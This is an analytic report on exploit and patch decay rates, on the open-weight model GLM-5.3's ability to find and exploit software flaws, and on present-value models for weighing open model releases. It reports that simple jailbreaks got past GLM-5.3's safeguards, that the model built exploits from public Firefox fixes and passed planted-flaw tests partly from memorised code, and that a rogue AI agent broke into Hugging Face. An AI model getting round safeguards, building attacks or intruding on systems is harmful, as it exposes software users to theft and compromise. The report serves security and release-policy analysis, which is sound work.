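The constant rate fits well. An average life of 6.9 years implies a decay rate of 0.145 per year. At that rate, half of the exploits would die within 4.8 years and three-quarters within 9.6, close to what Ablon and Bogart observed. The fit is worse early on, where the first quarter would die within 2.0 years but the observed figure was 1.5.

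They also estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-days in a year. That looks inconsistent with the average life, which implies a loss of 13 to 14% a year. Part of the explanation is that 5.7% is the median of yearly figures that varied widely. The survival analysis also excluded some very durable exploits, including 13 for products that their makers no longer update. The two figures would give a government quite different estimates of the risk of keeping a flaw secret, so 5.7% shouldn't be treated as a precise annual risk.

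All the data came from one group, BUSBY, which withheld an estimated 20 to 30 recent exploits as too sensitive. Ablon and Bogart think the collection resembles what a sophisticated government might hold. It is probably a poor guide to ordinary criminals' tools. The few exploits BUSBY built on flaws bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

Attackers can also repair an exploit that has stopped working. Many exploits combine several flaws, and replacing the one that became public may be enough. Once BUSBY's researchers had found a usable flaw, they typically needed only 22 days to build a working exploit. Groups with this skill can keep attacking long after any one tool stops working, provided they keep paying for the work.

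### How quickly organisations install fixes

RAND's measurement ends when a flaw becomes public, which is when many owners first learn that they have something to fix. Sometimes they must then wait for the fix. *CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025) found that software libraries from the Apache project took a median of 117 days after disclosure to release a safe version, and one took almost 12 years. Half of the Android fixes in *Aftershock* (2026) reached the system's shared core within 22 days, but the median for Google's own Pixel phones was 181 days, based on only eight cases.

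Owners then have to install the fix. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Security Boulevard's *The Remediation Paradox* (2026) cites a 2026 report by the telecoms company Verizon, which found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43.

Verizon's figures draw on data from the security company Qualys, which tracked individual machines. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of cases (one flaw on one machine) were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. The share still open then levelled off at 9%, or about 47 million cases. The typical case took 9 days to close after detection, the same as before, but the number of cases had grown almost eightfold in four years. Abbasi concludes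 that no amount of extra staff can close the gap and that organisations need automated repair. Qualys sells such products, so that conclusion deserves some caution, but the figures for open cases don't depend on it.

The true remainder is probably larger than 9%, because Qualys can only track machines that someone has chosen to monitor, and most of the Windows machines that stayed vulnerable to EternalBlue were unmaintained.

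### Why one decay rate is a poor summary

If cases closed at a constant rate and 35% were still open after 28 days, the half-life would be 18 days. At that rate, only about 600 of the 527 million cases in the Qualys data would still be open after a year. A curve that levels off at 47 million leaves nearly 80,000 times as many open.

The reason is that owners differ. Careful ones install the fix in the first weeks and drop out of the count, so those who remain are increasingly the careless, the overstretched and the absent. The decay rate falls even if no individual owner slows down. A mixture of two groups describes this better:

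$$S(t) = 0.91\,e^{-\lambda_1 t} + 0.09\,e^{-\lambda_2 t}$$

If the slow 9% have the same 15-month half-life as machines exposed to EternalBlue, the fast group must have a half-life of about 16 days to match the 35% still open at day 28. The average machine would then stay open for about 80 days, and the slow 9% would account for three-quarters of the total exposure. The single rate fitted to the first month gives an average of only 27 days, so an analyst who used it would underestimate the opportunity for attack by a factor of three.

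Even two rates can't capture everything. In *How quickly do we patch?*, Kopriva (2025) spent 30 months tracking internet-facing systems that had flaws on CISA's list. For most flaws, the number of exposed systems fell in a roughly straight line and then levelled off. The sharper drops came when owners retired old systems rather than when they patched them. For example, the number of systems exposed to one flaw in Microsoft's email server fell steeply in the weeks after Microsoft ended support for the 2013 version. How long the remaining systems stay exposed may therefore depend more on how long people keep old hardware and software than on how fast they install fixes.

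Two later Windows flaws, BlueKeep and SMBGhost, also went unpatched on many machines, which suggests that EternalBlue was not unusual. About 240,000 machines were still vulnerable to BlueKeep a year and a half after its disclosure, according to ITPro's *BlueKeep is still haunting thousands of enterprise systems*. The SANS Internet Storm Center counted over 103,000 machines vulnerable to SMBGhost months after its fix came out in 2020.

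### Which figures AI has made out of date

AI-driven discovery has probably shortened the time a flaw stays secret in 2026, but there seems to be no new study like RAND's that measures by how much. If defenders with AI tools found and disclosed flaws three times as fast, the average life of 6.9 years would fall to 2.3. The 5.7% annual figure is probably too low now for the same reason. The estimate of 22 days to build an exploit is also out of date, since open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 can now build exploits.

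The evidence so far is indirect. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes flaw-reporting programmes that have closed because they received more reports than they could handle. Recorded Future (2026) counted 215 flaws under active attack in the first half of 2026, up from 161 a year earlier. Both findings are consistent with faster discovery, but neither measures how long a flaw had stayed secret.

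The figures on installing fixes are more recent, but they also predate the 2026 models. Verizon's data end in October 2025, according to CyberScoop. By then, 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, up from 20%. The slowdown in patching therefore began before those models arrived. Finding more flaws would add to the backlog unless AI also speeds up repairs.

EternalBlue's own half-life is the figure least likely to have changed because of AI. The flaw EternalBlue exploits has been public since 2017 and the fix is free, so finding flaws faster makes no difference to the machines that are still unpatched. They will stay exposed until somebody updates them or switches them off.

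## GLM-5.3: an open-weight model that finds software flaws, and the speed of patching

EternalBlue attacks a single flaw in Windows, so it loses targets as people update their machines. GLM-5.3, a language model whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026, can look for flaws in many kinds of software and build attacks on them. A security fix can stop one of those attacks, but attackers can then use the model to look for another flaw. How long it stays useful to attackers therefore depends on how fast developers find flaws, fix them and get the fixes to users.

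### From a restricted model to an open one

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release, as Chmura (2026) describes in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. Instead, the company shared the model with selected defenders through Project Glasswing, to give them a head start before attackers had anything as good. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, call Mythos Preview the first AI model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. Glasswing's participants used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

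Outside measurements support the claim that Mythos Preview was a large step. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits, and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend.

Open-weight models were well behind at first. Z.ai released its previous model, GLM-5.2, in June. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) using ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. A model's score rises as it progresses from triggering a flaw to taking control of the program. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview.

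In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached 32%. It never gained full control in any of the 41 cases, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.)

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the two-week restriction with OpenAI's and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register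 before using their most capable hacking models.

Two weeks gave the partners time to test the model, but hardly enough time to protect users from it. Organisations took a median of 43 days to patch flaws that the US government lists as under attack, according to Verizon. Even if a partner had reported a flaw on the first day and its developer had fixed it at once, many users would probably still have been exposed when the weights were released.

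### What testers found in September and October

CAISI concluded on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity, according to an assessment by Anthropic's researchers from later that month. Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, so these results call for some caution. A skilled user who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards altogether, so the exact percentages matter little in that case.

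Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

Building an exploit is only part of an attack. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 scenarios based on real incidents that required it to choose a way into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover from failures. According to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), it refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

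In another test, Irregular's researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted flaw by noticing the difference, but this doesn't help it find a real flaw that was already in the original. Such tests therefore probably overstate how well the model finds unknown flaws, and they are less informative about how well it exploits known ones.

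### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models is the time defenders have to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this lag by finding which earlier closed model performed about as well as a new open one. The tests included 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. An attack on one of the networks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

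| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's combined cyber score | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

The resulting range of 4 to 7 months is shorter than the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months in 2026 on its index of general ability, which covers much more than hacking.

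AISI warned that these figures could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview had made. GLM-5.3 provides some evidence. Its weights were released about 143 days after Mythos Preview was announced, so the lag was a little under five months if the two models are roughly equal, which they may not be. In Irregular's scenarios, the first closed model to show the kind of progress GLM-5.3 made was GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months for attacks with many steps.

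The open models were also cheaper. One long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. The lower cost partly offsets a lower success rate for an attacker who can make many attempts in private.

### Six Firefox releases in six weeks

The *patch gap* is the time between a security fix becoming public and users receiving it. A fix for Firefox can appear in the browser's public code before the developers release the version that contains it. Anyone who reads the fix can try to work out the flaw it corrects, then attack users who don't have the fix yet. This used to take scarce expertise, so few attackers could do it.

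*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports an earlier Anthropic test in which the company's Mythos Preview model built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without the source code. Keeping code secret is only a partial defence, because a model can compare the compiled program before and after a fix.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 in the same way for Epoch AI. They gave the model only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out, and up to 48 hours to find an attack. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, it built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer with no action beyond opening the page. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

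Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project, including preliminary tests and building a realistic test environment, cost over $100,000, or about $17,000 for each of the six attacks. A criminal would also have to pay some of these start-up costs, but only once.

The six out of six can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 8 out of 18, because the two tests counted different things. Anthropic counted individual fixes, while Ament and colleagues counted a version as compromised if the model found any way in. If a model can turn 44% of fixes into an attack, as Mythos Preview did, and five fixes are waiting, the chance that at least one yields a working attack is 95%, assuming the fixes are independent. A model could therefore compromise every version and still often fail on individual fixes.

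The successes also weren't independent. A fix revealed only the first weakness, and Firefox's other protections still guarded the user's files. In the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 got past those protections using another, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. The experiment covered only versions before 159, so it doesn't show how quickly the model could find another flaw to replace it.

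Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on those too. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. Both browsers now get weekly updates, so update speed can't fully explain the difference.

### Attacks that expire and an ability that stays

Suppose developers release a new version every C days, and an attacker needs D days after each release to build an attack that works until the next one. The share of the time in which the attacker has a working attack is

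$$\frac{C - D}{C}$$

An attacker who needs two days has a working attack 71% of the time with weekly releases, down from 93% if the developers used to release every four weeks. An attacker who needs only 12 hours, as GLM-5.3 did in its fastest attempt, has one 93% of the time even with weekly releases. Faster releases therefore help most against slow attackers. The formula also assumes that everyone updates at once, which makes the defence look stronger than it is.

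Each of these attacks lasts about a week, while the secret exploits in the RAND study lasted 6.9 years on average. But at $1,000 for each new Firefox version, an attacker could replace the attack every week for about $52,000 a year, provided that the model also kept finding ways past the browser's other protections. The attacker would pay for this upkeep, not Z.ai. It would be too expensive for many petty criminals, but not for a group that can make more than that from a single victim.

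Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to users sooner, and not publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Keeping fixes private would close the gap for as long as they stayed secret, but it would prevent volunteers from checking them. Shipping sooner leaves less time to test whether a fix breaks something else.

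The model's long-run usefulness depends on how many flaws remain for it to find. Let N₀ be the number of flaws in a program that GLM-5.3 could find today. If developers remove them at a rate r per month, and new code adds a flaws per month, the number left after t months is

$$N(t) = \frac{a}{r} + \left(N_0 - \frac{a}{r}\right)e^{-rt}$$

Suppose a hypothetical program has 100 such flaws, and developers remove flaws at a rate of 10% a month while adding 2 new ones a month. After five months, 69 flaws remain, and after ten months, 49. The number eventually levels off near 20, where developers add new flaws as fast as they remove old ones.

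The example shows roughly how much a head start helps defenders. If open models trail by ten months, defenders can remove about half of the flaws before attackers get a model that finds them, but fewer than a third if the lag is five months.

It also shows why GLM-5.3 might eventually become almost useless against well-maintained software. The released weights don't improve by themselves, while developers can check new code with ever better models before publishing it. If those models catch everything GLM-5.3 could find, a falls to zero and the number of flaws keeps shrinking. Attackers could delay this by training the model further or giving it better tools.

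If nobody maintains the software, r is zero and all 100 flaws remain. Even a large reduction may not protect a program if attackers need only one flaw. If an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each flaw, the chance of finding at least one is over 99% with 100 flaws and 64% with 20.

### How defenders used the head start

There is good evidence that defenders used the months after April to find many software flaws before GLM-5.3 arrived. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in disclosures of flaws after Mythos Preview and treats it as a sign that AI was finding them at scale. The 10,000 flaws from Glasswing are further evidence.

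Finding flaws is weaker evidence that users were safer, because a flaw remains a risk until someone fixes it. Z.ai said that its own models had found over 2,400 flaws, more than 1,000 of them serious. On 18 August, Z.ai's public register listed 2,436 flaws, of which the company had disclosed 53, according to *GLM-5.3* (2026) by the Italian firm noze. Finders usually keep a flaw secret until the software's developer has had time to fix it, so many of the undisclosed flaws were probably still unfixed on that date, ten days before the weights came out.

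Counts of flaws can also be inflated. noze points out that in the research behind CyberGym, a benchmark on which Z.ai reported a high score, manual checking of 759 crashes confirmed only 9 previously unknown flaws. Checking crashes and writing fixes both take skilled labour. If AI produces reports faster than maintainers can process them, a longer head start mostly adds to the backlog.

### The disclosures of October 2026

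In the second half of October, researchers disclosed so many serious flaws that some people called the month "Black October". The most disruptive were two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) cites an estimate that they affected more than 70% of the internet. Many organisations, including parts of the British government, took their websites offline.

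Two security teams had found the flaws independently, using closed models from OpenAI and Google. A 2024 audit had already found one of them, but the PHP Foundation didn't fix it because it had more urgent problems, its developers couldn't agree on a fix, and nobody could see how to exploit it. AI models are good at turning such theoretical weaknesses into working attacks, so a flaw that was harmless in practice in 2024 may not be now, and attackers have more opportunity the longer it stays unpatched.

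PHP's developers announced on 20 October that a fix would come the next day. Attackers were already using the flaws when it arrived. The PHP Foundation blamed a leaked video of the attack and another company's early publication of fixes. Silcock, a software developer who claims no expertise in security, concludes that once anyone announces a security fix, defenders should assume a working attack exists. That seems a sensible rule for software as popular as PHP. Some critics thought the danger of PHP2Shell was exaggerated, because AI-written exploits often depend on unrealistic assumptions about the target.

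A flaw of the highest possible severity came to light the same month in GitLab, a system that programmers use to store and manage code. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that it affected 12 years of releases and could let an outsider without an account run code on a company's own GitLab server. Someone tried to use it against Alpine Linux, which makes a widely used operating system. Alpine's staff rebuilt the server and found that updating GitLab had not been enough, because their copy of Ruby, a programming language that GitLab depends on, still had the flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026). So an administrator who promptly installs the obvious update can still be exposed.

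None of this shows that GLM-5.3 caused the wave. People used closed models to find the PHP flaws and were trying to get the flaws fixed. An open model could have helped others build attacks once the news was out, but these accounts don't establish which tools the attackers used.

### Was the damage manageable?

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued a few weeks before the October disclosures that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month when Lambert made this argument, and Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert expected more security incidents, but thought existing trends would accelerate rather than break suddenly.

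Lambert revisited the argument on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), largely standing by it but now "nervous". Lambert doubted that "fine" was the right word for what would be an expensive and difficult period for the software industry. The day before, news broke that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions. Lambert didn't treat this as proof of a new kind of harm, because cryptocurrency companies have a long history of large thefts.

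Lambert contrasts this view with predictions from April. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expected "chaos". Anthropic wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Lambert calls the case against open weights a falsifiable prediction, but Anthropic's statement is hard to falsify because it uses "could" and gives no date.

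Lambert seems to be right that the public evidence up to the end of October showed no collapse of essential services. One reason is that an attack needs more than an exploit. Lambert says of the Firefox experiment that a hacker would still have to get people to visit the malicious page. Anthropic lists finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection as separate work that takes time and resources. The simulated networks in the British tests had no active defenders, and GLM-5.3 failed to complete ten of Irregular's 13 scenarios.

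The argument about April is much weaker. Defenders had had Mythos Preview for nearly five months when GLM-5.3 came out. If attackers had had an equally good model on the first day, those 10,000 flaws would still have been there to exploit. A quiet September therefore can't show that an April leak would have been harmless, and it may partly show that withholding the model worked.

A month or two is also a short time to judge a tool. Attempts to use EternalBlue kept rising for nearly two years after it leaked. Nobody can easily see what people do with an open-weight model, either. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals could run teams of AI agents privately through every stage of a break-in. Anthropic published accounts of such attacks by users of its own models because it could see what they were doing. No provider can see what people do with downloaded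 weights, so a lack of reports is weaker evidence of a lack of attacks.

The harm GLM-5.3 adds also depends on what attackers could use instead. Between its release and the end of October, no other open-weight model was known to match it. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3, in early November, and Ament and colleagues note that early results suggested it might be better at finding software flaws. If so, GLM-5.3's advantage over other open-weight models lasted little more than two months. Attackers as a group would lose nothing when it ended, since they would have the newer model.

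### Defenders with the same weights

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an "open shield" and offered to scan the code of open-source projects for flaws. These scans could be valuable to volunteers who maintain important software without access to a programme like Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too.

The best-known defensive case is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July 2026 break-in. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* that the AI agent that broke in was running on OpenAI's models. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped this attack could stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this claim overstated.

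Papadatos makes the stronger argument in this exchange. GLM-5.2 helped a capable security team analyse an intrusion after it happened, which is useful but different from preventing attacks on people without such a team.

An article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on securing public and private systems. "Unwinnable" goes too far if a five-month delay lets defenders remove thousands of flaws. The recommendation is hard to dispute, whoever is right about open weights, because the weights of GLM-5.3 are already public and defenders can now change only the software it could be used to attack.

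## Putting decay rates into a risk-benefit calculation

GLM-5.3 could help defenders most in its first months and still help attackers years later. Judging whether such a release does more good than harm requires adding up effects that arrive at different times, which a present value does. The benefits, harms and rates in the examples below are illustrative because nobody has measured all of them for any real release.

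### A fading benefit and a lasting harm

Suppose a release brings benefits worth b a year at first, and that this amount decays at a rate d. With a *discount rate* r, a benefit that arrives after t years counts for only e^(−rt) of the same benefit today. Adding up all future years gives

$$\int_0^\infty b\,e^{-dt}\,e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{b}{r+d}$$

Harms that start at h a year and decay at a rate k add up in the same way, so the net present value of the release is

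$$\frac{b}{r+d} - \frac{h}{r+k}$$

In this example, a release initially produces yearly benefits of b = 100 and yearly harms of h = 20. The benefits decay at a rate of d = 0.5, halving about every 17 months, while the harms decay at k = 0.05, halving about every 14 years. With a discount rate of r = 0.03, the benefits are worth b/(d + r), or about 189, and the harms h/(k + r), or 250. The release is a net loss of about 61, even though its benefits start out five times as large as its harms.

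The release breaks even when

$$\frac{h}{b} = \frac{r+k}{r+d}$$

which is 0.15 in this example. The initial harm would have to be less than 15% of the initial benefit for the release to do more good than harm. If benefits and harms decayed at the same rate, the break-even ratio would be 1, and comparing their sizes on release day would give the right answer.

Yearly harm overtakes yearly benefit after about three and a half years, but the running net total stays positive for about 17 and a half years. An analyst who stopped counting after ten years would report a net gain of 50.

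The choice of discount rate matters just as much:

| Discount rate | Benefits | Harms | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 400 | −200 |
| 3% | 189 | 250 | −61 |
| 6.25% | 178 | 178 | 0 |
| 35% | 118 | 50 | +68 |

At a 3% discount rate, a death 23 years from now counts half as much as a death today. Many philosophers reject this, arguing that a death is equally bad whenever it happens. On their view, the top row is the right one for deaths.

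The bottom row uses the 35% annual discount rate from the closest published model. That model, in Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), compares ways of releasing an AI model that both attackers and defenders could use. At 35% a year, harm ten years away counts for only 3% of the same harm today. Commey calls the numbers illustrative and varies many of them, but keeps the discount rate fixed. A high discount rate can stand in for decay, since the formula adds the two rates together. But it shrinks benefits and harms alike, so it hides any difference in how fast they fade. Commey's model has no separate decay rates, and it represents the harm of being unable to recall the weights as a one-off loss.

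### Upkeep, and who pays for it

Suppose that spending 25 a year on monitoring and retraining keeps the benefit at 100 indefinitely. The net benefit is then 75 a year, worth 75/0.03 = 2,500. That is ten times the harm, so upkeep reverses the result.

Half of the 2,500 comes from the period after the first 23 years, and few organisations maintain the same system for that long. If upkeep stops after T years and the benefit then decays as before, the benefit is worth

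$$\frac{75}{r}\left(1-e^{-rT}\right) + \frac{100}{r+d}\,e^{-rT}$$

Ten years of upkeep gives 788. Eleven months would be enough for the benefits to equal the harms, so a system doesn't need permanent funding to be justified if its upkeep works this well.

Upkeep often works less well, as it did for the deepfake image detectors. If the same 25 a year only halves the decay rate, to 0.25, upkeep is worthwhile for just two and a half years. The benefits then come to 213, still less than the harms.

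The organisation that pays for upkeep may also receive only part of the benefit. A hospital pays to maintain a sepsis model, for example, but much of the benefit goes to its patients. If upkeep fully prevents decay, an operator that receives less than about 27% of the benefit would save money by letting the system deteriorate, but the public would lose far more than the operator saved.

Attackers may have a stronger incentive to pay for upkeep, because they keep what they steal. A group that pays for new Firefox attacks every week will continue as long as the attacks bring in more than they cost. The decay rate k therefore depends partly on how profitable crime is, which the model's developer cannot control.

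### If somebody else would have released it anyway

Suppose another developer would publish an equivalent model L years later. The first release is then responsible only for the harm before that date:

$$\text{added harm} = \frac{h\left(1-e^{-(r+k)L}\right)}{r+k}$$

Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tests, so L = 0.5 years is a reasonable guess for a developer considering publishing a leading closed model. With that value, the added harm falls from 250 to about 10.

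The benefit needs the same adjustment, because legitimate users would also have had the other model half a year later. Replacing h with b and k with d gives an added benefit of about 44, which exceeds the added harm of 10 by 34. An analyst who adjusted only the harm would compare 189 with 10 and greatly exaggerate the case for release.

The added-harm formula is the same as stopping the count after L years, so the running total from the first example applies here too. The release has a net benefit if an equivalent model would otherwise appear within 17 and a half years. Few people would confidently predict a longer wait for any AI model, so assuming that somebody else will follow is almost enough by itself to conclude that the release has a net benefit.

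Nobody knows L in advance, and Commey handles this by giving a substitute a constant chance λ of arriving per unit of time. The expected added harm then becomes

$$\frac{h}{r+k+\lambda}$$

so the prospect of a rival release acts like extra decay.

Commey also lets different groups obtain substitutes at different speeds. In the baseline, skilled attackers wait about 13 months on average and ordinary defenders about 17. Attackers with money can steal a model's weights or buy access through intermediaries, while a volunteer who maintains open-source software usually can't. Withholding a model may therefore delay defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop. This is a serious argument for release, though Commey acknowledges that nobody has measured either waiting time.

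The added harm can also last longer than the added benefit. Suppose legitimate users could rent an equally good closed model within six months, while offenders who fear being traced would wait three years for another open one. The added benefit is still 44 but the added harm is 53, so the release does more harm than good. Offenders who make abuse images are a real example.

An equivalent model elsewhere may not completely replace the first one. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that it does so only if attackers know about it, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. A would-be terrorist who doesn't know about it might rely on a famous but less capable model. Accidents are different because the harm from bad medical advice, for example, depends on how many people use a model, regardless of which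 other models are available.

Commey's results show how much the best release policy depends on the analyst's assumptions. Commey compares keeping an AI model on the developer's servers, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with almost no safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards came out best in 44% and keeping the model on the developer's servers in 18%. The latter share rose to 32% when Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions and fell to 8% when Commey narrowed them. Commey notes that these percentages don't estimate the chance that a policy is right.

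### Harm that appears in nobody's account

If five developers publish equivalent models on the same day, each can say that its release added no harm, because the other four would have caused the full harm of 250 anyway. If they publish six months apart instead, the first is responsible for an added harm of 10 and the other four for none, which leaves 240 of the 250 attributed to no developer.

Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who has worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have become ill even without working at its mine, but courts in some places would still hold every company liable. In October 2025, at least six AI companies had safety policies that referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to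 relax safety rules by arguing that a competitor had killed more people.

The small figure is still right for some decisions. A developer that can control only its own release, and is sure the others will go ahead, should compare 44 with 10. A government that could restrict all five should compare 189 with 250, as should developers negotiating a joint agreement. The same release can therefore be reasonable for each developer individually but harmful when all five do it.

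Splitting the totals equally would make the five accounts add up, with each developer recording a benefit of 38 and a harm of 50. A single developer can't use these shares to work out what would happen if it held back, but they keep the full harm on record. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a commitment with a similar effect. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its contribution to the total is limited.

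### A rare disaster instead of a steady loss

Some of the most worrying harms, such as an engineered epidemic, would come all at once or never. If a release creates a 0.5% chance of disaster each year, the chance of at least one disaster in 20 years is

$$1 - 0.995^{20} \approx 9.5\%$$

If the yearly risk starts at 0.5% and decays at a rate of 0.05, the chance is again about 9.5%, but over all future years rather than the first 20.

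Suppose the harm from the disaster would be 4,000. The expected harm in the first year is then 0.5% of 4,000, or 20, and with the same decay rate the expected total is 250, as in the first example. But the harm would not be a steady loss: in about nine out of ten possible futures the release causes none, and people would look back on it as a success.

A few years without a disaster is weak evidence about a risk this small. Even if the estimate of 0.5% a year is right, there is a 97.5% chance that the first five years pass without one. Özcan and colleagues warn that the lack of a catastrophe from open-weight models so far is not evidence of safety. That is almost exactly right for a risk of 0.5% a year, but it would be wrong for a risk of 50% a year, because the chance of five years without a disaster would then be only 3%.

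In this example, the release does more good than harm if the initial risk is below about 0.38% a year. The calculation can't settle whether it does, because no existing test could distinguish a risk of 0.3% from one of 0.5%, but it can at least show people who disagree which number they disagree about.

An expected value also counts one loss of 4,000 the same as 200 separate losses of 20. A society can usually recover between small losses but may never recover from a large enough disaster, which is a good reason to give the disaster more weight. Commey leaves rare losses from permanently available weights to future work. The formula also leaves out the value of waiting to learn more before deciding.

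### Long remainders, growth and slow starts

Like the number of unpatched computers, a harm may fade quickly at first and then level off. Suppose 90% of the harm decays at a rate of 1 a year and the other 10% never decays. The total is

$$20\left(\frac{0.9}{0.03+1} + \frac{0.1}{0.03}\right) \approx 84$$

and the permanent tenth accounts for almost four-fifths of it. An analyst who fitted one rate to the first year's decline would get 23.

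Benefits can also persist after a model goes out of date, since it may already have helped somebody fix a software flaw or discover a drug. If 10% of the benefit in the first example were permanent, the total benefit would rise from 189 to 503, twice the value of the harms. Lasting benefits are probably the best reason to doubt that fading performance makes a release harmful on balance. An evaluation that measures only a model's current accuracy would miss them.

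Uncertainty about a decay rate also raises the expected total, because slow decay adds more to the total than fast decay removes. If k is equally likely to be 0 or 0.1, the expected harm is 410, compared with 250 at the average rate of 0.05. If d is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the expected benefit is 278, compared with 189 at the average rate of 0.5. Analysts should therefore calculate the total for each plausible rate and average the totals, instead of averaging the rates first.

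Growth can offset decay. If the number of attackers using a model grows at a rate g, the total harm is

$$\frac{h}{r+k-g}$$

With g = 0.05, growth exactly cancels the decay, and the harm rises from 250 to 667. Growth of 30% a year in the number of legitimate users similarly raises the benefits from 189 to 435. These formulas fail once growth is as fast as decay and discounting combined, because the total then has no limit. No real harm or benefit grows forever, so the analyst has to decide when the growth will end.

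Many releases also start slowly, since people need time to learn how to use them. Suppose use reaches 63% of its potential after one year and 86% after two. The benefits fall from 189 to 123, because much of the potential benefit fades before people can use it, while the harms fall only from 250 to 231. But the harm in the first year is little more than a third of what it would have been with immediate use, so an early review would make the release look safer than it is, as an early review of EternalBlue would have done.

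### When the people harmed get none of the benefit

A positive net present value means that the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off, but it doesn't mean that they will. For example, other people's enjoyment of an image generator doesn't compensate someone depicted in a sexual deepfake.

Different decay rates also mean that benefits and harms reach different people at different times. In the first example, 93% of the benefit arrives within five years, while two-thirds of the harm comes later. Some of the people harmed later may be children today, with no say in the decision.

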